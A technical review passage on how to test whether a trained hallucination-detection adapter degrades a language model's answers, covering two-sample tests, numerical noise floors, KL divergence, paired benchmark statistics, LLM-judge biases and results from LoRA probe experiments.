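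Two-sample tests compare sampled answers as a whole. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for customers who can see a provider's text but not its probabilities. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both models and counts, for every pair of answers to the same prompt, the positions at which the tokens match. The test statistic is

average match within the original's answers + average match within the other model's answers − 2 × average match between the two

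If the models are the same, answers from different groups match as well as answers from the same group, and the statistic is close to zero. To find out how large the statistic could be by chance alone, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute the statistic each time.

The test detected changes such as low-precision weights and hidden watermarks with a median power of 77.4%, using 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. Power is the share of trials in which a test detects a real difference. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 had a different output distribution from Meta's released weights.

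Their fine-tuning experiment is the closest to training a monitoring adapter. They trained all the weights of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples at a very low learning rate. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A low-rank adapter with a KL penalty may do less damage, but this result is a reason to test prompts far from the monitor's subject.

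Two-sample tests use samples from both models, so they cover the paths that a comparison on the original model's text leaves out. But matching by position detects only changes in how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model writes "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and another writes "red bus" or "blue car" with equal probability. Each word is equally frequent at its position in both models, so the expected statistic is zero, even though the models never write the same phrase.

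A result of "no difference" also depends on the prompts and the number of samples. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known commercial models, and warned that passing it doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the samples evaluated. But with enough samples, a test that can detect the relevant kind of change will reject any adapter that alters the probabilities at all. The estimated distance between the models is therefore more useful to a developer than a pass or fail result.

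### The noise floor

All these measures can be nonzero even when a model's weights have not changed, because of the rounding effect described earlier. *LLM-42* (2026) traces this effect to matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation. Small differences then carry over from layer to layer and token to token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) argues for measuring token probabilities across repeated runs, because they can vary even when the chosen token stays the same.

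A developer therefore needs to compare the original model with itself before comparing it with the adapted one. Running the same job twice isn't enough, because batching can also change the output. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text through a small Qwen model twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs gave the same top token at all 32,640 positions. The batched run changed it at 62 positions (0.19%), all of them places where the top two logits had been within 0.05 of each other.

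Even such low per-token rates can affect a large share of answers. If 0.19% of tokens flip independently, about 43% of 300-token answers contain at least one flip. In the same researchers' tests on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers changed in at least one place when the batch size went from 1 to 32, before they added a training penalty meant to reduce the problem. Someone who saw half of all greedy answers change after attaching a monitor might therefore blame the adapter for changes caused mostly by rounding.

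The noise also depends on numerical precision, text length and batch size. In a comparison of number formats on one processor, batching flipped no tokens in 32-bit arithmetic, 45 in the more precise of two 16-bit formats and 320 in bfloat16, the less precise one. The effect of text length was erratic. With 512-token texts, batch size had no effect. With 384-token texts, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of the positions, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. The self-comparison should therefore use the same precision, text lengths and range of batch sizes as the comparison with the adapted model.

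The comparison should also run both models in the same software. Karvonen and colleagues ran the unmodified Qwen3-30B-A3B in vLLM and in Hugging Face's library, and the same seed led to the same token 95% of the time. Rounding the weights to 8 bits within vLLM left agreement at 97%, so changing the program altered more of this model's tokens than rounding its weights did. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and the choice of subnetworks can depend on the other requests in the batch. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such gap between the programs. A developer who runs the original model in vLLM and the adapted one in a research library could still be measuring mostly the difference between the programs.

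The noise floor for KL divergence seems to be around 0.001 nats or lower. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching in bfloat16 typically changed the gap between the top two logits by about 0.084. If the two tokens are equally probable, this change gives a KL divergence of 0.0009 nats, and far less where the model is confident. Thinking Machines reports a similar figure from a reinforcement learning run, where the divergence between the program generating text and the program training the model stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. The divergence fell to exactly zero once both programs computed identical results.

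A divergence of 0.1048 nats is about a hundred times that noise, and 0.0046 nats is about five times. The comparison is rough because the models and software differ. Obeso and colleagues list a divergence of 0.0000 for the frozen model. The value is zero because the model's weights were unchanged, and it doesn't measure how much the model's predictions vary under load.

Developers can also remove the noise instead of measuring it, using the Thinking Machines routines described earlier. Any remaining difference then comes from the adapter, but the server runs more slowly. A test of 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. For an offline comparison of a few hundred prompts, the extra time hardly matters. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible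 RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, another serving engine.

### Numerical effects of capturing activations

Capturing activations for a frozen probe could change the rounding, for example by reducing the number of requests the engine processes at once. The activations take up memory that the engine could otherwise use for the key-value cache.

Some capture tools also require the operator to turn off prefix caching or chunked prefill, which affects the arithmetic, as Thinking Machines explains. Some attention routines add up cached and new tokens separately, in blocks of fixed size. With blocks of 32, 80 cached tokens take up three blocks and 48 new ones take up two, for five partial sums. If the engine processes the same 128 tokens together, it needs only four partial sums. The totals are equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding may make them differ in the last digits.

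No published work seems to measure how much capturing activations during generation affects the output. Karvonen and colleagues captured activations this way and compressed them into short fingerprints, but they tested whether the fingerprints could be used to detect a changed model, not whether capturing them changes the text. The size of the batching effects suggests that capture would occasionally flip the choice between near-tied tokens but would not consistently reduce quality.

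An operator could check this by replaying the same recorded traffic twice with capture off and once with it on. The difference between the two runs without capture gives the noise floor, and any additional difference in the third run is due to capture. Repeating the test with deterministic routines would be stricter. If the probe only reads activations, the outputs with capture on and off should then be identical to the last digit, and any difference would point to a fault in the capture code or a change in the routines the engine uses.

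## Measuring change in task scores and judged quality

KL divergence doesn't show whether an adapter makes a model's answers worse. Suppose one digit in a 500-token answer decides whether a calculation is right. The original model gives the correct digit a probability of 95% and a wrong digit 5%. The adapted model gives the same two digits 30% and 70%, so it gets the problem right 30% of the time instead of 95%. KL(adapted‖original) is 1.50 nats at that digit, but because the models agree at every other position, it averages only 0.003 nats over the answer, which is less than the 0.0046 nats of the adapter trained with a KL penalty.

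The average can also be high when no answer has become wrong. If the original model is evenly split between two synonyms at every tenth token, and the adapted model gives one of them 90%, the average is 0.037 nats, twelve times the earlier figure.

Obeso and colleagues trained one adapter with a KL divergence of 0.061 nats that scored 72.1% on a knowledge test, and another with a lower divergence, 0.0506 nats, that scored 67.6%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in models modified to run faster. The original model's certainty about a token predicted whether the faster model would choose a different one, but had almost no relation to how much the change damaged the answer.

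KL does track task scores well in quantised models, whose weights are rounded. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy fell roughly linearly as KL rose across seven models, as long as the damage was small. This relationship may not hold for monitors, because training pushes an adapter in a particular direction, whereas rounding errors have no such direction. Developers therefore need to measure task performance directly.

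### Benchmark scores and their standard errors

The usual knowledge and reasoning test in this literature is MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option questions on school, university and professional subjects. Obeso and colleagues gave the model no worked examples and had it reason in writing before choosing an option.

The scoring program then has to find the chosen option in the text, which can go wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that the same answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scored 23.2% under one extraction rule and 56.6% under another. If an adapter changes how a model phrases its final answer, the score may fall even though the model's ability hasn't. Developers should read some of the answers the program marks wrong.

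For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 71% on MMLU, it is √(0.71 × 0.29/14,042), or about 0.4 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*), or about 0.54 points if both score about 71%. These formulas need adjusting when several questions share a passage. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the unadjusted one.

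### Testing for non-inferiority

The original model in Obeso and colleagues' experiment scored 70.9% on MMLU, and the adapter with a divergence of 0.0046 nats scored 71.2%. The difference is well within the noise, but this alone doesn't show that the adapter is safe, because a small enough test would miss even a large loss.

In a non-inferiority test, the developer chooses the largest acceptable loss in advance and checks whether the data rule out anything worse. With a margin of 1 point and independent runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the change is

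0.3 − 1.645 × 0.54 ≈ −0.6

This is above −1, so the adapter passes. The example only illustrates the method, since the margin was chosen after the results were known. If the adapted model had scored 70.7%, the bound would have been −1.1 and the adapter would have failed, even though a drop of 0.2 points is far from statistically significant. With standard errors this large, an adapter that has no effect on accuracy would pass only about 58% of the time.

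*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known noise floor. An operator who already serves a model with 8-bit weights could set the margin to the loss caused by rounding the weights. Few people seem to set margins. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

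*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) set the largest acceptable loss at 3 points on 542 programming tasks, or about 16 tasks. The 4-bit version of a model with 3 billion parameters passed this test easily. For the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the p-value was 0.051 after correction for multiple tests, so neither quite passed at the 5% level. The 542 tasks were too few to rule out a 3-point loss for those two models, but the result doesn't show that they were worse.

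### Paired tests and answer flips

Both models answer the same questions, so a developer can compare them question by question. Suppose 5% of MMLU answers, or 702, change between right and wrong. The other 13,340 don't affect the difference in score. If 330 answers go from right to wrong and 372 from wrong to right, the net gain is 42 questions, or 0.3 points.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the two models are equally accurate, the variance of the difference is the share of changed answers divided by the number of questions. With 5% of answers changed across 14,042 questions, the standard error is √(0.05/14,042), or about 0.19 points instead of 0.54. The lower bound in the example rises from −0.6 to about 0. An adapter with no effect on accuracy would almost always pass with a 1-point margin, and about 84% of the time with a half-point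 margin.

McNemar's test uses the same counts to check for a loss of accuracy. If the adapter has no effect on accuracy, each changed answer is equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Out of 702 changes, 374 or more from right to wrong would happen less than 5% of the time, so the test would flag a net loss of 0.33 points. Kübler and colleagues used this test on a Llama-3.1-8B model with a quantised cache and attention. Accuracy over several benchmarks had dropped by 0.79 points, and the p-value was 0.00002. Treating the two scores as independent overstated the error and made the loss harder to detect.

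Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) named these changes between right and wrong "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They compared six quantisation methods on seven tasks and found that accuracy changed by at most 2 points while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The gains and losses nearly cancelled because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so those change more often. In a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, 4-bit rounding changed 5.0% of the correct MMLU answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones. The model had three other options for each question, and a third or more of the incorrect answers that changed became correct.

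Singh later confirmed this pattern in 1,707 comparisons collected from public records, where the median flip rate was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right.

However, Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur in unmodified models. When Kaplan sampled two answers to each of 40 hard problems from the same model, the outcomes agreed on only 31. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) therefore reruns the unmodified model with different batch sizes and input orders and reports those flips too. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that changing the serving engine, batch size or low-level routines flipped 6 to 16 of 2,400 decisions in two models, and that every 4-bit version flipped more.

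If the model samples its answers, random changes between right and wrong answers also widen the error of a paired test. Miller recommends averaging several answers per question. In an example where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of a score. Lowering the sampling temperature can also reduce this random variation, but Miller advises against it because it tests different behaviour from what users receive.

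### Benchmarks that leave room to see a loss

The number of questions a non-inferiority test needs depends on the flip rate d and the margin m. For an 80% chance of passing an adapter with no true effect, it is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d/m²

The table applies this formula to the typical flip rates that Singh found in compressed models. An adapter may cause more or fewer flips, and the MMLU-Pro figure comes from only five comparisons.

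| Benchmark | What it tests | Needed for a 2-point margin | Needed for a 1-point margin | Questions available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 2,164 | 8,656 | 14,042 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder knowledge and reasoning | 827 | about 3,300 | about 12,000 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,184 | about 4,700 | 1,319 |
| IFEval | Following format instructions | 800 | about 3,200 | 541 |
| GPQA (main set) | Graduate-level science | 749 | about 3,000 | 448 |

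The formula is correct for the one-sided test described here. Singh presents these numbers as sufficient for a two-sided equivalence test with 80% power, but they give that test only about 60% power.

IFEval and GPQA have too few questions to test even a 2-point margin with one answer per question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging repeated answers reduces the standard error of a paired comparison on 164 questions from about 4 points to 1 to 2 points.

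A benchmark's difficulty also has to suit the model. If a model does little better than guessing, its score can't fall much further. The median GPQA score in Singh's data was 37.3%, about 12 points above chance. Easy questions can also hide a loss, because the right answer leads the alternatives by so much that a moderate disturbance doesn't change the model's choice. In Kaplan's tests of a 7-billion-parameter model, rounding the weights to 3 bits lowered quality on a seven-point scale by 0.1 points for arithmetic word problems and 1.1 points for multi-step mathematics. A method that skips the upper layers for some tokens reduced the number of correct answers to the multi-step problems from 19 of 27 to 6.

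For models with around 8 billion parameters, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and multi-step mathematics are all hard enough to show a loss. The strongest current models answer nearly all of MMLU and GSM8K correctly, so their developers need harder questions. They can find these by running the original model several times on a large pool and keeping the questions it usually, but not always, gets right. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, and their method shrank MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the flips. Developers should then run the original model again on the questions they keep, because some of the answers used for the selection were correct by luck.

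### Refusals, instructions, long outputs and code

Multiple-choice questions rarely trigger a refusal, so an adapter could make the model much more cautious without lowering its MMLU score. A developer can test for this with harmless prompts that sound dangerous and with plainly harmful ones, and count the refusals that the adapter adds or removes. Even if none of 500 harmless prompts leads to a new refusal, the true rate of new refusals could be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would refuse 6,000 more of them.

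IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. It is useful for testing monitors because an adapter may disrupt a model's formatting without affecting its knowledge.

Small errors can build up over a long answer, so some prompts should call for answers as long as the longest ones users request. Perplexity is a poor measure of these errors because, as Kaplan observed, a model that repeats itself can score better than one that writes normally. Simpler measures work better, such as average length, the share of answers that hit the length limit and the share that repeat a sentence.

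Code is easier to check because a computer can run it. Kaplan's procedure extracts the longest code block from the answer, removes the model's own tests and print statements, and runs hidden tests in an isolated process with a time limit. A single wrong character can make a program fail, so testing code may reveal damage that a reader would overlook in prose.

### Judging open-ended answers

Most open-ended requests have no correct answer, so developers often have another language model, the judge, pick the better of two answers. Arena-Hard-Auto, the source of the prompts for the KL measurements described earlier, was built for such comparisons. According to *JudgeArena* (2026), the original version has 500 prompts, and its judge writes its own answer before giving one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one side to a clear win for the other. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons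 it wins, with ties usually counting as half a win, as in *SP^2DPO* (2026).

The benchmark's standard version compares every model with a fixed older one. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports 94.4% agreement with human rankings of 20 models, or 98.6% after adjusting for style. But many of those models differ widely in ability, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a judge distinguishes a model from a slightly altered copy. To test monitors, Obeso and colleagues compared each adapted model directly with the original, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

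A bootstrap gives an interval for the win rate. The developer draws prompts at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original set, and recomputes the win rate. After many repetitions, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results form a 90% interval. Obeso and colleagues used 100 repetitions, so only about five results lie beyond each end of the interval. A few thousand repetitions would take almost no extra computation, because the judge doesn't have to run again.

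The unit of resampling matters more. The adapter with a divergence of 0.0046 nats had a win rate of 52.8% and a 90% interval of about ±2 points, which suggests that the monitor improved the model's answers. 1,500 independent coin flips would give an interval this narrow. If the judge compared 750 pairs of answers in both orders and the software resampled single verdicts, the software treated two verdicts on the same answers as independent evidence. Resampling whole prompts could widen the interval to as much as ±3 points, which would include 50%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason, and cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

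Measuring win rates also takes many prompts. With 500 prompts, one verdict each and no ties, the margin must be about 5.6 points for a harmless adapter to have an 80% chance of passing. For the same chance, a 3-point margin requires about 1,700 prompts.

### Biases of model judges

A larger sample doesn't remove a judge's systematic preferences. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers where the fair verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other, so a score of 0.76 could mean a split of 88% to 12%.

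Style had the strongest effect. The judges preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, with scores from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73 to 97% for four of the five judges. The effect of length varied by judge, from 0.44 in favour of longer answers for Llama 3.3 to 0.12 in favour of shorter ones for Claude Sonnet 4. Answer order had little effect, with scores of at most 0.04.

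In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen judges and found that a preference for elaborate answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, and it also strongly favored whichever answer came second. Because order effects persist, developers should still run each comparison in both orders. Soumik's procedure counts a tie when the two verdicts disagree.

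These biases matter for monitors because an adapter can change the style or length of answers. Obeso and colleagues collected much of their training text with prompts that ask for as many specific details as possible. An adapter trained on this text might make the model write longer answers, and a judge that favours length could then rate those answers as highly as before even if they were less accurate.

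Statistical correction can't solve this using the verdicts alone. In the usual model, the chance that answer a beats answer b depends on

(quality of a − quality of b) + c × (length of a − length of b)

where c is the judge's preference for length. Adding 0.1 × length to every answer's quality and subtracting 0.1 from c leaves the expression unchanged, so no number of comparisons can separate quality from bias. Xu and colleagues found two ways out. The developer can obtain trusted labels for some of the answers, or show the judge the same content in a short and a long version to measure its preference directly. A cheaper precaution is to remove the formatting from both answers and report their average lengths next to the win rate.

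Random mistakes by the judge pull the win rate toward 50%. Suppose the adapted model's answer is better in 40% of cases and the judge is right 80% of the time. The measured win rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%, so a deficit of 10 points below 50% looks like 6. A margin may therefore permit a larger loss than it appears to. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects win rates with a small set of human labels that show how often the judge errs.

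Kaplan checked the judge by sampling two answers to each prompt from the unmodified model. The true average difference between them is zero, so a clear preference for either set would point to a fault in the procedure. Over 220 prompts, the measured difference was −0.05 points on the seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08. To test whether the judge could detect damage, Kaplan also included modifications known to be harmful, and the judge ranked them in the right order.

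### An acceptance test for a new monitor

A developer can combine these methods into one test, with the cheapest checks early on:

1. **Fix the rules.** Choose the prompts, scoring programs, sample sizes and margins before looking at any output from the adapted model. The margins might be 1 point on MMLU, 2 points on GSM8K, new refusals on 1% of harmless prompts and a win rate of 45%.
2. **Measure the noise floor.** Run the original model twice under realistic load and record the KL divergence, the flips and the difference in judged quality. Then attach an adapter with its B matrix at zero, so that any further difference beyond rounding comes from the software.
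3. **Check the distribution.** Compare the KL divergence with the noise floor, on text from both models, and read the passages with the largest values. If the average is far over budget, retrain before paying for more tests.
4. **Run the paired benchmarks.** Test knowledge, multi-step reasoning, instruction following, code, refusals and long outputs. For each, report the lower bound on the change and the number of flips in each direction.
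5. **Run the judged comparison.** Use both orders, resample whole prompts and have people label some of the pairs. Include an adapter trained without a KL penalty as an example of known damage.
6. **Accept the monitor only if it passes every check.**

If a monitor must pass every check, the risk of accepting one that fails any margin stays at 5% without a correction for multiple tests. But this requirement makes harmless monitors more likely to fail. If five independent checks each pass a harmless monitor 80% of the time, it passes all five only 33% of the time. Samples should therefore be larger than a single test would need, to raise the pass rate of each check. At 95% each, a harmless monitor passes all five 77% of the time.

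When developers train ten adapters and submit the best one, the winner's score is partly luck. In a ranking of nine models by MMLU score, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons. The simplest solution is to choose the adapter on one set of prompts and run the acceptance test on another.

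## Controlled experiments on adapters in the generating model

Few experiments measure detection and preservation on the same adapters. In the most complete one, Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes on Llama-3.1-8B with different penalties and measured both for each probe. With a KL penalty of suitable strength, the probe kept about 90% of the adapter's gain in AUC, and the model's answers showed no clear loss of quality. But these preservation results cover only one fairly small model, and the study's headline detection scores come from adapters that had a much weaker safeguard and damaged the answers.

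### Labels and their errors

To get training labels, the researchers had five models answer fact-seeking questions about specialised topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. They gave each answer to Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web, marked the exact words of each name, date, figure or citation, and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Items with either of the last two labels counted as invented. Each answer cost about $0.70 to label.

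A human annotator checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84% of them (95% interval roughly 71 to 92%). For a larger check, the researchers had a model rewrite Wikipedia passages and insert 904 known errors. The labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. It correctly labelled every inserted error that it marked as an entity, and missed the rest because it didn't mark them.

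Missed errors have little effect on the long-form test scores, because these tests count only marked entities. False flags stay in the test and limit the AUC any detector can reach. Suppose half of the marked entities are really invented and the false flags fall at random on the rest. About 14% of the entities labelled as invented would then be real, and a perfect detector would have an AUC of 0.93 instead of 1. The false flags probably don't fall at random, since obscure facts are harder to confirm than famous ones. An adapter could therefore raise its AUC partly by learning what is hard to verify online. When the stronger Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers, the AUC of the probes rose by about 0.01.

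### Training and detection scores

The head reads the layer at 95% of the model's depth, and each LoRA probe has adapters in all the layers below it. The head's training starts with a token-wise loss, which compares every token's score with the label of the entity it belongs to. This target is crude because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong. The researchers therefore gradually shift the weight to a span-maximum loss, which uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity.

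Suppose the three words of that phrase get scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the date is invented. The token-wise loss is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.2 − ln 0.9 = 4.0, so training would push up the scores of "born" and "in". The span-maximum loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.1, because it uses only the highest score. If the date is real, a low span-maximum loss requires every token in the phrase to score low.

The researchers trained the two Llama probes on about 25,000 labelled answers from all five models, and the other three probes on 2,000 answers each. Training the probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model took less than two hours on one H100 processor. The table shows the results on 1,000 prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. Recall is at a 10% false positive rate.

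| Model | AUC, linear | AUC, LoRA | Recall, linear | Recall, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 64.5% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.820 | 0.873 | 53.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.838 | 0.895 | 54.3% | 66.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.848 | 0.889 | 57.5% | 67.6% |

The adapter raised recall by 8 to 12 points in every model. The improvement was about as large on HealthBench, a set of medical questions held out of training, where recall for the smaller Llama model rose from 58.4% to 68.0%. On the LongFact prompts, methods based on the two Llama models' uncertainty about their own words reached an AUC of at most 0.76. The claim that LoRA probes outperform linear ones is therefore well supported for this task, although even the best probe in the table misses more than a quarter of the invented entities while flagging a tenth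 of the real ones.

### The cost to the model's answers

For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers compared six configurations. KL divergence is in nats per token, and AUC is on LongFact.

| Configuration | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.0000 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.8535 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.8938 |
| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.8938 |
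| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.50 | 0.0610 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.8880 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.0506 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.8939 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.50 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.8898 |

Without a KL penalty, the adapter added 0.0403 to the AUC. It also lowered the MMLU score by 7.5 points, and the judge preferred the original model's answers almost twice as often as the adapted model's. With the penalty at 0.50, the adapter added 0.0363 to the AUC, or 90% as much, while the divergence fell by 96%.

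Much of the unpenalised adapter's effect on the text did not improve detection. The weak KL penalty halved the divergence without changing the AUC, and cutting the divergence by another factor of eleven lowered the AUC by only 0.0041. Nearly all of the improvement is therefore possible with a divergence below 0.005 nats per token, which fits the prediction that the frontier rises steeply from zero and then flattens. It flattens even sooner than the square-root approximation suggests. Under that approximation, raising the divergence from 0.0046 to 0.0506 would multiply the improvement by 3.3, but it grew by a factor of only 1.1. The approximation applies to the probe's loss, though, and AUC may level off earlier.

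The table has no error bars for AUC. Some of the 0.0041 could be ordinary variation between training runs, in either direction.

### What the headline scores describe

The LoRA probes in the table of five models used the default language-modelling penalty, with λ = 0.01. In the smaller Llama model, that adapter had a win rate of 34.4% and lost 3.5 points on MMLU. A developer who let it generate text would get the reported AUC of 0.894 but clearly worse answers. The 70-billion-parameter model has the highest detection scores, but the researchers published no KL divergence, win rate or MMLU score for it. They recommend the KL penalty and used it in a later experiment on withholding doubtful answers, but they measured its effect on output quality only in the 8-billion-parameter model. No published replication seems to have measured it in a larger one.

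The detection scores also come from text that the original model wrote, so they apply to a separate path, in which the original model answers and an adapted copy reads the answer. The adapted copy's low win rate would not matter to users there, because they would never see its text, but the copy would need its own forward pass. On a shared path, the adapted model writes the text that its head judges, and the AUC on that text could differ.

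There is some indirect evidence that the difference would be small. Obeso and colleagues tested each model's LoRA probe on answers from the other four models, and the AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value for the model's own answers. An adapted model differs much less from its original than Llama does from Gemma. Still, a loss of 0.04 would cancel the adapter's advantage, so it would be worth labelling some of the adapted model's answers. Labelling 1,000 answers would cost about $700.

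The comparison of penalties also leaves out recall. If the KL penalty reduced the recall gain by the same proportion as the AUC gain, the λ = 0.50 probe would catch about 67% of invented entities at a 10% false positive rate, compared with 59% for the linear probe. But recall and AUC can change by very different amounts. When Liang and Wang removed a span-level term from their training loss, AUC fell by only 0.013 while recall at the same false positive rate fell by 17 points. The comparison of penalties could miss a similar loss. Obeso and colleagues do not report recall for any probe at a 1% false positive rate, which matters more for a busy service.

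### Type and strength of the penalty

Win rates are available for many more values of λ:

| λ | Language-modelling penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| 0.01 | 34.4% | 32.5% |
| 0.05 | 39.0% | 39.7% |
| 0.10 | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| 0.20 | 42.0% | 44.7% |
| 0.50 | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| 0.90 | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| 0.99 | 50.4% | 52.4% |
| 0.999 | 48.7% | 48.9% |
| 0.9999 | 48.2% | 46.3% |

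Both penalties brought the win rate close to 50% once they were strong enough. At λ = 0.20, judges still clearly preferred the original under either penalty. With the KL penalty, the win rate rose by 8 points between λ = 0.20 and 0.50. Because λ has no fixed scale, 0.50 may not be enough with a different loss or dataset.

The KL penalty is the better choice on the available evidence. At λ = 0.50, it gave a slightly higher AUC than the language-modelling penalty, a higher win rate and one-thirteenth of the divergence. The language-modelling penalty had the higher MMLU score, 72.1% against 71.2%, but the gap is about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. That penalty's effect on divergence was erratic. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.50 increased the divergence from 0.0502 to 0.0610. Obeso and colleagues attribute such increases to overfitting, which the theory predicts for this penalty.

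The measures conflict most for the weak penalties. Compared with no penalty, either penalty at λ = 0.01 halved the divergence and recovered about 4 points on MMLU, but the win rate didn't improve. This may be because, as described earlier, the divergence is measured only on the original model's answers, while the judge read the adapted model's. Developers who looked only at the divergence would conclude that they had removed half of the damage.

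At the other end of the scale, λ = 0.9999, the win rate under the KL penalty fell to 46.3%, with a 90% interval of about 44 to 49%. This is odd because so strong a penalty should hold the adapted model very close to the original, and two identical models would tie. The adapter may have drifted on prompts unlike the training text, where the penalty doesn't apply. Chance is a simpler explanation, since with ten settings, one 90% interval would miss the true value on average, and these intervals may be too narrow. The five strongest KL settings have an average win rate of 50.7%, which is good reason to believe that a strong KL penalty preserves quality.

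### Joint training that is meant to change the answers

Some developers want the adapter to change the model. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) trained a detection head and LoRA adapters together so that the model would also hallucinate less. The model answers questions from supplied passages, and a hallucination is any claim that the passages don't support. They built 4,623 questions on facts that Wikipedia editors had sourced to references dated after May 23, 2024, so that the models could not know the answers from training. About half of the prompts left out the passage needed to answer the question.

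The head is a small three-layer neural network attached to the middle of the model. The training loss is the ordinary language-modelling loss plus the token-wise detection loss, with equal weights and no KL penalty. In Obeso and colleagues' notation, this corresponds to a language-modelling penalty with λ = 0.5, though their detection loss is different.

In Llama-2-7B, joint training raised the AUC for detection using middle-layer activations from 0.789 to 0.896. Fine-tuning on correct answers without a detection loss didn't help, and in Llama-3.1-8B it made the hidden states less useful for detection, so the gain seems to come from the detection loss and not just from further training on the subject.

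Llama-2-7B's answers changed a great deal. Its hallucination rate on the test questions fell from 57.0% to 13.3%, and it declined to answer 45.2% of them, close to the ideal of about 50%. Ridder and colleagues report that language quality and relevance did not suffer. The new behaviour is plainly better on this task, but this doesn't show that the adapter is safe in a general assistant. Many questions there arrive without any passage, and the same readiness to decline could stop the model from giving good answers.

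As in the earlier examples, a low average KL divergence would not rule out such a change. If a model samples its answers, lowering the share with hallucinations from 57.0% to 13.3% requires a divergence of at least

0.133 ln(0.133/0.570) + 0.867 ln(0.867/0.430) ≈ 0.41 nats

per answer. Over 100 tokens this could be as little as 0.004 nats per token, which is below the 0.0046 of Obeso and colleagues' best adapter. The bound says nothing about what the *RAGognizer* adapter's divergence really was.

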